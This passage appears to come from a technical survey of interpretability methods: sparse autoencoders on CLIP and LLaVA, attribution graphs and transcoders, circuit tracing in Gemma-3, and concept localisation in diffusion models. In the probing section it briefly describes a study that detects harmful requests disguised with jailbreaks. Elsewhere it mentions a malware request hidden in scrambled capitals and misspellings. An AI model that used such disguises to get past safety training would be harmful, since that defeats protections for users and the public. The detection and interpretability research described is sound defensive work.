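They also defended CLIP against written labels, like the "iPod" note on the apple, by removing 495 features that responded to text in images. This lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 0.7 percentage points. The table compares this defense with Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that adds a learned token to CLIP's text input, on RTA-100, PAINT and a dataset by Materzyńska and colleagues.

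| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Removing SAE features | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

On its own, Joseph and colleagues' defence beat the older method on only one dataset, by one point, though they describe it as state of the art. Combining the two methods is more impressive, and works because they change different parts of CLIP. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) steers CLIP with SAE features chosen without labels. With a larger encoder, it reports better classification on all three datasets tested, though the gains were smaller than with a smaller encoder.

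In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Pach, Karthik and colleagues asked whether SAE features are easier to interpret than CLIP's neurons. They scored each feature's monosemanticity by averaging the similarity between pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly. A separate vision model, DINOv2, was used to measure similarity. A feature that fires only for koalas scores high, while one that fires for both telephones and rulers scores low.

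They checked the score against human judgement by showing people the top 16 images for each of two units and asking which set was more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 such questions, the majority answer matched the score 79% of the time. Agreement rose from 56% when the two units' scores were nearly equal to 94% when they were far apart.

The best original neuron in each layer scored 0.01, while the best SAE feature scored between 0.57 and 1.00. Even in an SAE no wider than the layer, about 90% of features beat the original neurons. Part of this gap comes from how the score treats negative activations. It rescales each unit's activations to between 0 and 1, so if a neuron ranges from −3 to 3, an image with zero activation still gets a weight of 0.5. Most images therefore count towards the neuron's score, whereas an SAE feature gives them a weight of zero.

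The SAE also explained less of the variance when its features were more readable. Its features were most focused when it could use only one per image, but it then explained just 31% of the variance. It explained 67% with 20 features per image and 75% with 50.

Pach and colleagues inserted an SAE between LLaVA's vision encoder and its language model. They gave LLaVA a blank white image, asked for a love poem, and increased the activation of a pencil feature in every image token. The poem turned into one about pencils. In a larger test, they asked for a one-word description and compared the word with the images that most activate the steered feature. Steering raised the similarity from 0.21 to 0.26, an increase about half as large as the gap between random pairs (0.185) and correct ones (0.283). Steering a feature found in the vision encoder can therefore alter the language model's output without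 modifying the language model.

### Do pictures and captions share features?

CLIP places images and captions in one vector space, so researchers can train a single SAE on both, as *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (2025) does with a TopK SAE. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) finds that most features fire mainly for one modality. For example, a feature might fire for pictures of dogs but rarely for the word "dog". Many of these features have a counterpart in the other modality that points in a similar direction and responds to related inputs. The study calls these links "bridges".

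The sparsity penalty could produce this split even if CLIP had a single dog direction. Suppose a picture of a dog is the sum of a "dog" direction and an "image" direction, and a caption is the sum of the same "dog" direction and a "text" direction. All three directions are perpendicular and have length 1. An SAE that describes the picture with two features, "dog" and "image", incurs a penalty of 2λ. If it instead uses a single feature for "dog in a picture", pointing halfway between the two, the activation is √2 and the penalty is 1.41λ. If the dictionary is large enough, training will therefore favour separate dog features for pictures and captions.

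*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) offers some support for this account. It uses matching pursuit, which chooses features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. The features chosen early capture what is specific to images or to text, and those chosen later respond to both.

But this account can't explain every case. If split features were a concept plus a modality direction, they should point partly along the directions that separate images from text. The study of bridges found many that are nearly perpendicular to those directions. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) questions the more basic assumption that a concept has the same direction in both modalities. An SAE gives each feature one decoder direction, so if the image and text directions differ, a shared feature can't fit both well, and two features may describe CLIP more accurately than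 one.

*Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) proves, under certain technical assumptions, that whenever an aligned embedding space has a split dictionary, it also has an unsplit one that aligns the modalities better. To favour unsplit dictionaries, the paper uses group sparsity, which in its usual form penalises the feature activations of a matching image and caption together. If both activate the same feature with strength 1, the penalty is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, compared with 2 if they activate separate features. The paper applies this method to CLIP and to a similar model for sound and text. Because the method rewards shared features, finding more of them isn't independent evidence of how CLIP organises concepts.

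These results don't contradict the finding about Claude, because CLIP processes images and text in separate encoders and compares only their outputs, whereas Claude processes both in the same layers. The training data also matters. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on captions transfer to images better than SAEs trained on images transfer to captions, which fits the finding that Claude's text-trained features also respond to photographs.

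Agarwal, who found that the logit lens failed on graph tokens, makes a stronger claim: that SAEs cannot capture interactions between modalities. For CLIP this is true of any single vector, because an image vector contains nothing about the caption. The interaction happens when CLIP compares the two. Leaving aside constants, errors and rescaling, that comparison is

image · caption ≈ Σ_i Σ_j f_i · g_j · (d_i · d_j)

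where f and g are the feature activations for the image and the caption. Every term is the contribution of one pair of features, so an SAE can help to describe this interaction after all.

In a VLM, attention mixes image and text information, so one activation can depend on both. For example, a feature could compute ReLU(v + t − 1), where v is 1 if the picture shows a dog and t is 1 if the question asks about a dog, so that it fires only when both are true. But an SAE at one layer can't show how earlier layers combined v and t. If the model keeps them as separate features at that layer and combines them later, the SAE will have a feature for each but none for the combination. Agarwal is therefore right that a single SAE doesn't explain how modalities interact, but too pessimistic about whether its features can represent the result.

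### What the dictionaries get wrong

The sparsity penalty that leads to split features also causes a problem in text called absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for birds and another for penguins. A single penguin feature that includes the bird direction incurs a smaller penalty than two active features, so the bird feature stops firing on penguins. Its label still looks right because everything that activates it is a bird, but anyone using it to detect birds would miss the penguins without warning.

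Feature splitting is a related problem. One San Francisco feature in the smallest Claude dictionary corresponds to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The finer features may all be meaningful, but in that case what counts as a feature depends partly on the dictionary size researchers choose.

Researchers also lack a list of a real model's true features to check an SAE against. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features. Three of four leading types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, but the result shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a correct dictionary. Claude's SAEs explained a similar share of the variance.

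### The comparison with linear probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether SAEs are useful in practice. The task was to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including ones disguised with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They also made harmless requests look dangerous, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous-sounding text contains. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, with different disguises. They expected a classifier built on a few SAE features to generalize better to the test prompts, because it would have fewer irrelevant patterns to rely on.

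An ordinary linear probe detected harmful prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC (the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one) of 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Classifiers with about 20 features could, and they also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than the probe when the datasets and disguises changed. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

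Some of the loss came from the reconstruction error. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions lost 0.002 AUROC on familiar kinds of prompts but 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The part of the activation that the SAE discarded therefore contained information that helped the probe generalise.

The SAEs helped find a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, and it separated them because only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers fixed this flaw before the comparison, and the fix also benefited the linear probe.

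Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions across a wide range of datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, and found that simple methods could also reveal such flaws. Two of these researchers were also on the DeepMind team, so the studies aren't fully independent. They recount in a forum post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative.

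Smith and colleagues gave basic SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in it. They still saw promise in using SAEs to explore unexplained behaviour, and in Matryoshka SAEs, which had substantially reduced absorption. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries, so that a small set of general features must reconstruct the activation without the specific ones.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment tested the wrong thing. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not give better classifiers, because classifiers that use few concepts may not generalise well. He thinks a fairer test would let people read the features and remove the ones a classifier shouldn't use. He had worked on such a case, in which researchers removed gender from a profession classifier without data labelled for gender. But he acknowledged that deleting gendered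 words had since worked well on the same task.

The DeepMind researchers answered that they had based their decision on several failures, including failed attempts to make models forget information. They said that if SAEs were a major advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat other methods. Marks's objection makes this one experiment weaker evidence about the quality of the dictionary, but someone who has labelled examples of a known concept should still try a linear probe first.

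In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, Peng, Movva and colleagues accept that SAEs may be worse for acting on concepts that researchers already know, but argue that they are especially good for discovering unknown ones. A probe can't do this without labels. To support the claim, researchers still need to compare SAEs with other methods of discovery, since simple ones found the same flaws in datasets.

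In June 2026, Anthropic also described using SAEs for discovery. Its researchers start from a transcript in which a model behaves worryingly, look for important active features, and then use these to monitor other transcripts. This is difficult because even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme therefore averaged the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation and trained an SAE on the averages.

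When Qwen-2.5-7B gave a wrong answer to a number puzzle, the ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged SAE had a feature for incorrect answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn from ten candidates 74% of the time using averaged features and 95% of the time using ordinary ones, which often preserve specific words.

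## Attribution graphs: following a computation from image to answer

A sparse autoencoder lists the features that are active at one point in a model, but it doesn't show how earlier features produced them. An attribution graph adds those connections for a single prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the likely next words, and each edge shows how much one node contributes to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that most later work follows. A companion paper from Anthropic, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

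### Transcoders

MLP layers are the main obstacle to drawing such a graph. When a feature in layer 5 affects one in layer 8, part of the effect passes through thousands of neurons, and each neuron's response also depends on everything else in the residual stream. A transcoder gets around this by predicting the MLP layer's output from its input x.

A transcoder uses the same encoder and decoder formulas as a sparse autoencoder, but instead of reducing the error in reproducing x, training reduces ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖², where TC(x) is the transcoder's output. Each feature has an encoder vector e, which detects the feature, and a decoder vector d, which the feature adds to the residual stream.

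Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. This shortens the paths through the graph. For an analogy between capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with ordinary ones, which produced long chains of near-identical Copenhagen features activating one another. With ordinary transcoders, Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the model itself works this way, the cross-layer graph leaves that out.

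### Building the graph

Researchers can build a replacement model by substituting trained transcoders for all the MLP layers. In an 18-layer test model with 10 million transcoder features, the replacement model's top prediction for the next word matched the original's about 50% of the time, on prompts chosen to exclude easy words. Errors in early layers disrupt later ones, so the replacement model is too inaccurate to study directly.

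Researchers therefore build a local replacement model for one prompt. It keeps the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed at their values from the original run. At each layer, it also adds back the transcoder's error as a separate "error node" that nobody can interpret. Adding back the errors makes the outputs match the original model's exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two models work the same way.

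With these parts frozen, the effect of one feature on another's input is linear. For a source s with activation a_s and a target t, the edge is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

w(s→t) = d_sᵀ · J · e_t

The matrix J describes how the frozen attention heads and the residual stream carry a vector from the source's layer and position to the target's. The number w is called the virtual weight. With cross-layer transcoders, researchers sum these terms over all the layers the source contributes to. Apart from constants, a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges.

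Take a graph with three nodes: a "Dallas" feature, a "Texas" feature and the score for the word "Austin". Suppose the Dallas feature has an activation of 2 and a decoder vector of (1, 0.5), and that a frozen attention head carries half of this vector to the last token. There, the Texas feature has an encoder vector of (1, 0). The virtual weight is 0.5 × (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.5, so the edge is 2 × 0.5 = 1. With no other input, the Texas feature has an activation of 1. If its decoder vector is (0, 3) and the unembedding vector for "Austin" is (0.5, 1), the other edges follow in the same way:

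| Edge | Source's activation | Virtual weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Texas → "Austin" | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Dallas → "Austin" | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

"Austin" gets a score of 4, of which 3 comes through Texas and 1 directly from Dallas. According to the graph, removing the Texas feature would lower the score to 1, and reversing its sign would lower it to −2.

Real graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, so researchers prune them. To score each node's influence, they take the absolute value of every edge, rescale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1, multiply the edges along each path from the node to the output, and add up the results. In the example, Texas supplies 0.75 of the input to "Austin" and Dallas 0.25. Dallas also supplies all of the input to Texas, so its total influence is 0.25 + 1 × 0.75 = 1. Dropping the least influential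 nodes typically makes a graph ten times smaller and reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20%.

Even then, several features often play the same role. In a prompt where the model had to complete an acronym, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter, D, mattered. Researchers merge such features into "supernodes" by hand, because Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method good enough. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed a clustering technique to reduce the work.

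Feature labels can also be misleading. In May 2026, Anthropic reported on two features that both seemed to represent green. When the model was asked for the colour of grass, inhibiting the first feature changed its answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the second did not. The second fed mainly into features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. When the model was asked for the code for green, inhibiting this feature changed the answer to the code for blue. Knowing what a feature feeds into helps modestly in predicting its effect. Claude Opus 4.7 had to pick out which of several similar features would change an answer, and was scored on a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking. Its score improved from 0.457 to 0.381 when it could see the features' later connections as well as the texts that activate them.

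Finally, researchers test the graph on the original model by inhibiting or activating a supernode and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". It could have worked out that the state is Texas, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* finds evidence of both in the graph. One route goes from Dallas to Texas, then combines Texas with features for "say a capital". Another goes directly from Dallas to Austin.

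When the researchers inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened while the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, it gave answers that weren't capitals. They then traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find features for California. Inhibiting the Texas features and activating the California ones in the original prompt made the model answer "Sacramento". This result is the best evidence for the intermediate step because it is the specific wrong answer that step would lead us to expect, whereas almost any damage to the model could have made "Austin" less likely. Some swaps to places that aren't US states also worked, but they needed a stronger intervention.

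The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. Sometimes error nodes hide the computation. When a user asked for malware in scrambled capitals and misspellings, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what triggered the refusal. In other cases the important feature is inactive. Claude has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. A graph of active features leaves these out, so researchers have to know to look for them, for example by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented Michael Batkin.

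In a more systematic check, Ameisen and colleagues found that the influence a graph assigns between two features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature on the later one. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8). The differences grew considerably over further layers, so short steps in a graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

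### What frozen attention leaves out

Because the method fixes the attention weights, a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why a head attended to the earlier token, which is sometimes all that needs explaining. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". Older work on induction heads explains more, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could look like a step backwards in this case.

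Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in the missing part. A head's attention score, before the scores are turned into weights, is the product of a query and a key. If both positions are written as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features. Leaving out constants and errors, it is

score ≈ Σ_i Σ_j f_i · g_j · (d_iᵀ · W_QK · d_j)

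where f and g are the feature activations at the query and key positions, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term shows how much one pair of features attracts or repels the head's attention.

In the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had already carried the information that "Aunt" came before "Sally". When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features in the keys of the important heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic names for aunts.

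A second case examined how the model answers whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another set did so when they clashed. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check simple sums. The researchers had expected the model to recall a banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

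The number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so Kamath and colleagues put an SAE at every layer and draw edges only between neighbouring layers. But because SAEs don't imitate MLP layers, the steps through those layers are no longer linear, and an edge may hold only for the prompt under study. Anthropic has also trained sparse replacements for attention layers, called multitoken transcoders, but Kamath and colleagues found that replacing attention led to larger errors overall. Their own method also doesn't automatically explain why a head ignored the other tokens it could have attended to.

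Other work studies attention heads directly. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space shared by queries and keys into a few interpretable parts. Attention scores are high when a query and a key align in one of these parts. Anthropic's HeadVis tool shows what a head does across a wide range of text, because the head's behaviour on a single task may not be typical.

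### Adapting the method to Gemma 3

Anthropic's own studies traced computations on text prompts. In May 2025 the company released software for making attribution graphs of open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). A group mostly at the University of Illinois extended it to images in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which studies Gemma-3-4B, a VLM from Google with four billion weights. Gemma's vision encoder divides an image into 4,096 patches and pools them into 256 image tokens. These enter a 34-layer language model, and the graph covers only the language model.

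Yang and colleagues trained an ordinary transcoder for each layer, with 48 features active per token. They used 144,000 stretches of text, 144,000 captioned photographs and 72,000 images with questions and answers. Training took about 60 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Transcoders trained on this mixture left less variance unexplained than ones trained on text alone, especially in the middle layers. But the researchers tested each kind on its own type of data, so the difference may arise because image tokens are easier to reconstruct.

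Attribution graphs needed two changes to handle image tokens. The first was to allow edges in both directions. In a text prompt, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, but Gemma's image tokens attend to one another in both directions.

The second was how to label the features. A researcher can learn what a text feature means by reading the words that activate it, but an image token has no word, and pooling makes it unclear which part of the picture the token represents. Yang and colleagues estimated this from the vision encoder's attention. They selected the most focused heads in its last few layers and multiplied their attention patterns together, which gives a rough map of where each image token's information came from. They also collected 20 to 100 extra pictures related to the traced image, such as 30 of sea otters, and found that these made the features much easier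 to interpret.

Computing a graph for a simple question about an image takes 20 minutes on one H100, but collecting the examples needed to label its roughly 1,000 features takes another 20 hours. Images are an inefficient source of examples, because a paragraph of text can provide hundreds of useful ones, while the 256 tokens of a plain picture may be no more informative than a single word. The researchers therefore analysed only features that appeared in a graph, and experts grouped them into circuits by hand.

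### What the Gemma graphs contained

Features that represent both how something looks and what it is called appeared only from about layer 20 of 34. Features in lower layers were mostly either visual or verbal, with some exceptions for simple things such as numerals. This fits Nikankin and colleagues' finding that image tokens become similar to text tokens in late layers. However, Yang and colleagues judged this pattern by inspecting features and don't report a count for each layer. Limiting the number of active features could also exaggerate the separation between visual and verbal features, as it may have done in the SAEs trained on CLIP.

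Pictures also activated features for associated concepts. A picture of Mars activated features for rockets and space shuttles, though none were in the image. A picture of a sea otter activated a feature for sea lions, which look similar, and another for animals with "sea" in their names, including sea urchins and sea cucumbers.

Yang and colleagues also traced Gemma's computation on an image of an unfinished sum, 1 + 2. They found features for the numeral 3 and for groups of three objects, and suggest that the model does part of the addition visually, though the evidence for this is thin. Higher layers also contained non-visual features for mathematical operations, which the researchers think may do the adding. They acknowledge that they can't easily tell a feature that helps compute the answer from one that merely represents it.

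The most practical case is a familiar error in which Gemma was shown a hand with six fingers and answered that there were five. The graph had a direct path from the image, through a feature for the appearance of a hand and then features for five, to the answer. Gemma seems to have recognised a hand and given the usual number without counting. The score for "6" was no higher than the scores for unrelated digits such as 7.

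It is less clear why the sixth finger had no effect. The paper's main text describes features for six as suppressed, but according to the appendix, the researchers found no such feature in the graph. If there was none, the vision encoder may have failed to pass on the extra finger, which is the explanation the researchers lean towards in the appendix. Alternatively, the transcoder may have lacked a feature for six, or had one that stayed inactive. These problems would need different fixes, and a graph that begins after the vision encoder can't show which one occurred.

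To test whether the circuits cause the output, Yang and colleagues gave Gemma the prompt "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars. They suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated those they had found in the graph for a picture of Earth. Later features and the answer both switched to Earth. This resembles the swap from Texas to California, but Anthropic changed features in the original model, while Yang and colleagues used a version with transcoders in place of the MLP layers. Their result therefore shows that the circuit works in that version, but the original Gemma might respond differently.

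The researchers acknowledge most of the other limits. They studied only one model, and its two-way attention between image tokens may have made the task unusually hard. The circuits depend on experts' choices, and there is little data on how often they correctly predict an intervention's effect. The attention maps sometimes missed the relevant part of the image. Many near-duplicate visual features fired together, like the repeated Copenhagen features in text. Cross-layer transcoders might merge these duplicates, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for training such transcoders at scale.

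### Later graphs for images

In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) ran more tests on the same Gemma model. They trained transcoders and SAEs of equal size and used each to rank image patches by how much they mattered for a word in a caption. In the individual pictures they show, removing the ten patches that the transcoders ranked highest lowered the word's probability more than removing those the SAEs ranked highest. They don't report an average over many pictures.

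As a control, they paired questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" with irrelevant photographs. Removing the top patches made almost no difference, but the same would be true of removing any patches, since these questions don't depend on the picture. The graphs are better evidence, because they contained hardly any connections from the image to the answer.

Damianos and colleagues then tested whether they could detect hallucinations from the shape of a graph. They took 150 of Gemma's answers to questions about images, 100 of them hallucinated, and measured five properties of each graph, such as how far its paths reached across the tokens. A simple classifier using these properties had an AUROC of 0.68, which is better than chance (0.5) but far too low for a practical detector.

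They also report that only 4 of 40,960 features fired for exactly one word, and conclude that the features don't have single meanings. This standard is too strict, because a good feature for dogs should fire on "dog", "puppy" and "leash". The 45 features that fired on all 2,413 words are a more serious problem.

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) examines the vision encoder, which both Gemma studies leave untraced. Its cross-layer transcoders typically explained 89–95% of the variance in the MLP outputs of two CLIP encoders. With the transcoders in place, CLIP sometimes classified images as well as before, particularly in the later layers. Keeping the contributions of four of the 12 layers was enough to recover its accuracy. So far this method attributes the output to whole layers, not to features, so it doesn't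 show how an encoder might lose a sixth finger.

In October 2025, Anthropic instead studied visual concepts using pictures made of text. The same feature in Claude responded to the eyes of a face drawn with keyboard characters, to the eyes in the code for a vector drawing, and to descriptions of eyes in several languages. Its response depended on context. An @ sign activated it only after enough of the face had appeared, and the circles for a dog's eyes stopped activating it if the code drew them before the body. Researchers could also change a drawing by manipulating features. When they inhibited a "say smile" feature, Claude drew a frown, and with weaker inhibition it drew a straight mouth.

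Some features respond both to a drawing written as text and to a description in words. This isn't evidence about photographs, because the drawings never pass through a vision encoder. The researchers didn't build attribution graphs for these features, and they don't explain how a row of characters activates the feature for an eye.

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) builds attribution graphs for the diffusion model FLUX.1. The first 19 of the model's 57 blocks process image and text tokens with separate weights but let them exchange information through attention. Mazur and colleagues trained transcoders for both kinds of token in these blocks, with the number of the denoising step as an extra input. Without this input, the text transcoders made twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

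Each graph explains a single feature at one position and one denoising step, not a whole picture. A feature can be active at any of 1,024 image positions, so a typical graph starts with about 10,000 nodes. Adding up each feature's contributions over all positions cuts the number of nodes roughly tenfold, but positive and negative contributions may cancel out. Computing a graph takes about 40 minutes on one H100.

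Mazur and colleagues tested their graphs more rigorously than either Gemma study. In ten experiments, raters blindly compared images made with and without an intervention. One aim was to correct the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour. For the same number of changed features, changing those chosen from the graph succeeded more often than changing the target feature alone, and ruined the object less often than changing features chosen because they tend to be active together. The transcoders cover only 16 of the 57 blocks, but the raters judged finished images, so the effects had to persist through the computation that the graphs leave out.

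## Image generators, speech models and robot controllers

In a language model, researchers can measure how an internal change affects the score of the next word. Image generators and robot controllers have no such score, so researchers have to judge a whole picture or movement. These models also build their output over several steps, each starting from the result of the last, so it is harder to tell what a change at one point did.

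### Mapping words onto a picture

In Stable Diffusion, the prompt influences the picture through cross-attention. Each image position i has a query vector q_i, and each prompt token w has a key vector k_w and a value vector v_w. The attention weight between them is

A_iw = exp(q_i · k_w / √d) / Σ_u exp(q_i · k_u / √d)

where d is the number of dimensions and the sum runs over all the prompt's tokens. The position then receives the value vectors, weighted by A. Suppose a prompt has only two tokens, "monkey" and "hat", and the scaled dot products at one position are 0 and 2. The weights are then 0.12 and 0.88, so this position mostly receives information about the hat.

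Plotting one token's weights at every position gives a map of where that word has influence. But every attention head in every layer produces a new map at every denoising step, so Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, enlarged all the maps for a word to the size of the picture and added them up. They decided against ordinary saliency methods because gradients would have required a separate backward pass through all the steps for every pixel, and small changes to the input produced a noticeably different picture.

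To test the maps, the researchers generated 100 pictures from ordinary captions and outlined the named objects by hand. They kept the parts of each map that reached at least 40% of its maximum, then divided the area where the map and outline overlapped by the total area the two covered. The average was 60.7%, compared with 21.1% for selecting the whole picture and 71.6% for a model trained to outline objects from a description. Human raters typically judged the maps good for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and fair for numbers and adverbs.

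The maps also helped describe some common errors. Given "a giraffe and a zebra", Stable Diffusion often drew only one of the animals, and the maps for two such words overlapped more when the picture was wrong. An adjective's map extended far beyond the object it described. When the researchers held the layout fixed and changed only the adjective, the whole picture changed.

These maps show where the model attends to a word, which is weaker evidence than an intervention. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews findings that attention patterns in language models don't reliably show what matters causally. In an image generator, the latent already contains a rough monkey after a few steps, so strong attention to "monkey" at those positions may be a consequence of the monkey being there. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual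 Interpretation* (2026) gets better maps by choosing the heads most relevant to a concept instead of averaging them all, but this doesn't settle whether the attention is a cause or a consequence.

### Where a style enters the picture

In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used activation patching on Stable Diffusion, with prompts that asked for an object in a particular artist's style. They added noise to the embedding of the artist's name, which removed the style, and then restored one layer's activations from the clean run at every denoising step, because the layer runs at each step. They measured the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the picture and the caption instead of a logit difference.

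Many of the denoising network's 70 layers could restore an attribute, and different attributes depended on different layers. The first self-attention layer mattered for style but not for objects, colours or actions. Surprisingly, most cross-attention layers had little effect. In the text encoder, the first self-attention layer at the subject's last token was the only location that mattered, and this was true for every attribute.

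The researchers then edited the model at that location by changing one weight matrix W to minimise

Σ ‖W · k_i − v_i‖² + λ‖W − W_old‖²

Here k_i is the vector that the matrix receives for an unwanted concept, v_i is the output it should give instead, and λ limits how far the weights move. The edit takes less than a second and could remove 50 artists' styles. The same edit failed in the other 11 layers of the text encoder. Patching found the layer where editing works, which it did not do in Hase and colleagues' experiments on GPT-J.

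Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found no such single location in the text encoders of SD-XL, which combines two versions of CLIP, or DeepFloyd, which uses the language model T5. They therefore reversed the experiment, giving the original prompt to most of the denoising network but a version without the artist's name to a few neighbouring cross-attention layers. They repeated this at each position in the network to find where it removed the style most effectively. The table shows the first layer of the most effective group for each attribute.

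| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SD-XL | 45 | 15 | 45 |

The groups contained two or three layers in the Stable Diffusion models and three to five in SD-XL, which has 70 cross-attention layers. DeepFloyd was again an exception, because the location varied with the prompt. A picture of the British monarch depended on layers from layer 6 onwards, and a picture of the US president depended on those from layer 12 onwards.

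Cross-attention layers seemed unimportant in the first study and decisive in the second, but the results are compatible. The first experiment tested whether one layer was sufficient while all the others still received a corrupted prompt. The second tested whether a few layers were necessary. It shows where the artist's name affects the picture, but the weights that produce brushstrokes in Van Gogh's style could be in other layers.

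Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, did a similar experiment on three newer models, PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA. They ranked each model's blocks by the size of the vector that a word's tokens add to the image, which depends on both how strongly the image attends to those tokens and what attention copies from them. They then gave the top-ranked blocks a neutral prompt, replacing "the Batman", for example, with "a character". Withholding an artist's name from four blocks of PixArt-α removed the style for about 80% of artists, but removing Van Gogh's style required around 12 blocks. In FLUX, the same procedure removed famous people and copyrighted characters more easily than animals, which suggests that information about animals enters through more of the network.

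### What repeated denoising does to a causal claim

In a run with 50 steps, each layer operates at least 50 times. If researchers restore a layer's activations at every step, they can learn that the layer matters but not when. They may also bring back a style that the layer did nothing to create. By the tenth step of a clean run, for example, the latent may already have some of Van Gogh's style, and the layer's activations could reflect it.

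In a 2023 test, Basu and colleagues added noise to the entire prompt and found that restoring the original activations in certain layers still produced something close to the original picture. The activations apparently carried much of the picture itself, which could partly explain why styles and objects seemed so widely spread through the denoising network.

The effect of an intervention also depends on the denoising step at which it is made. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate SAEs on early, middle and late steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They labelled each feature with the objects that tended to appear where it was active. From the features active in the first step, they could predict surprisingly well where objects would appear in the finished picture, although the model's estimate of the picture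 at that point showed nothing recognisable.

They then strengthened an object's features in one quarter of the picture and suppressed them elsewhere. In early steps, this moved the object. In the middle steps, interventions could still change the style but not the layout, and in the last steps they changed only fine texture. A claim that a feature controls an object's position is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the step.

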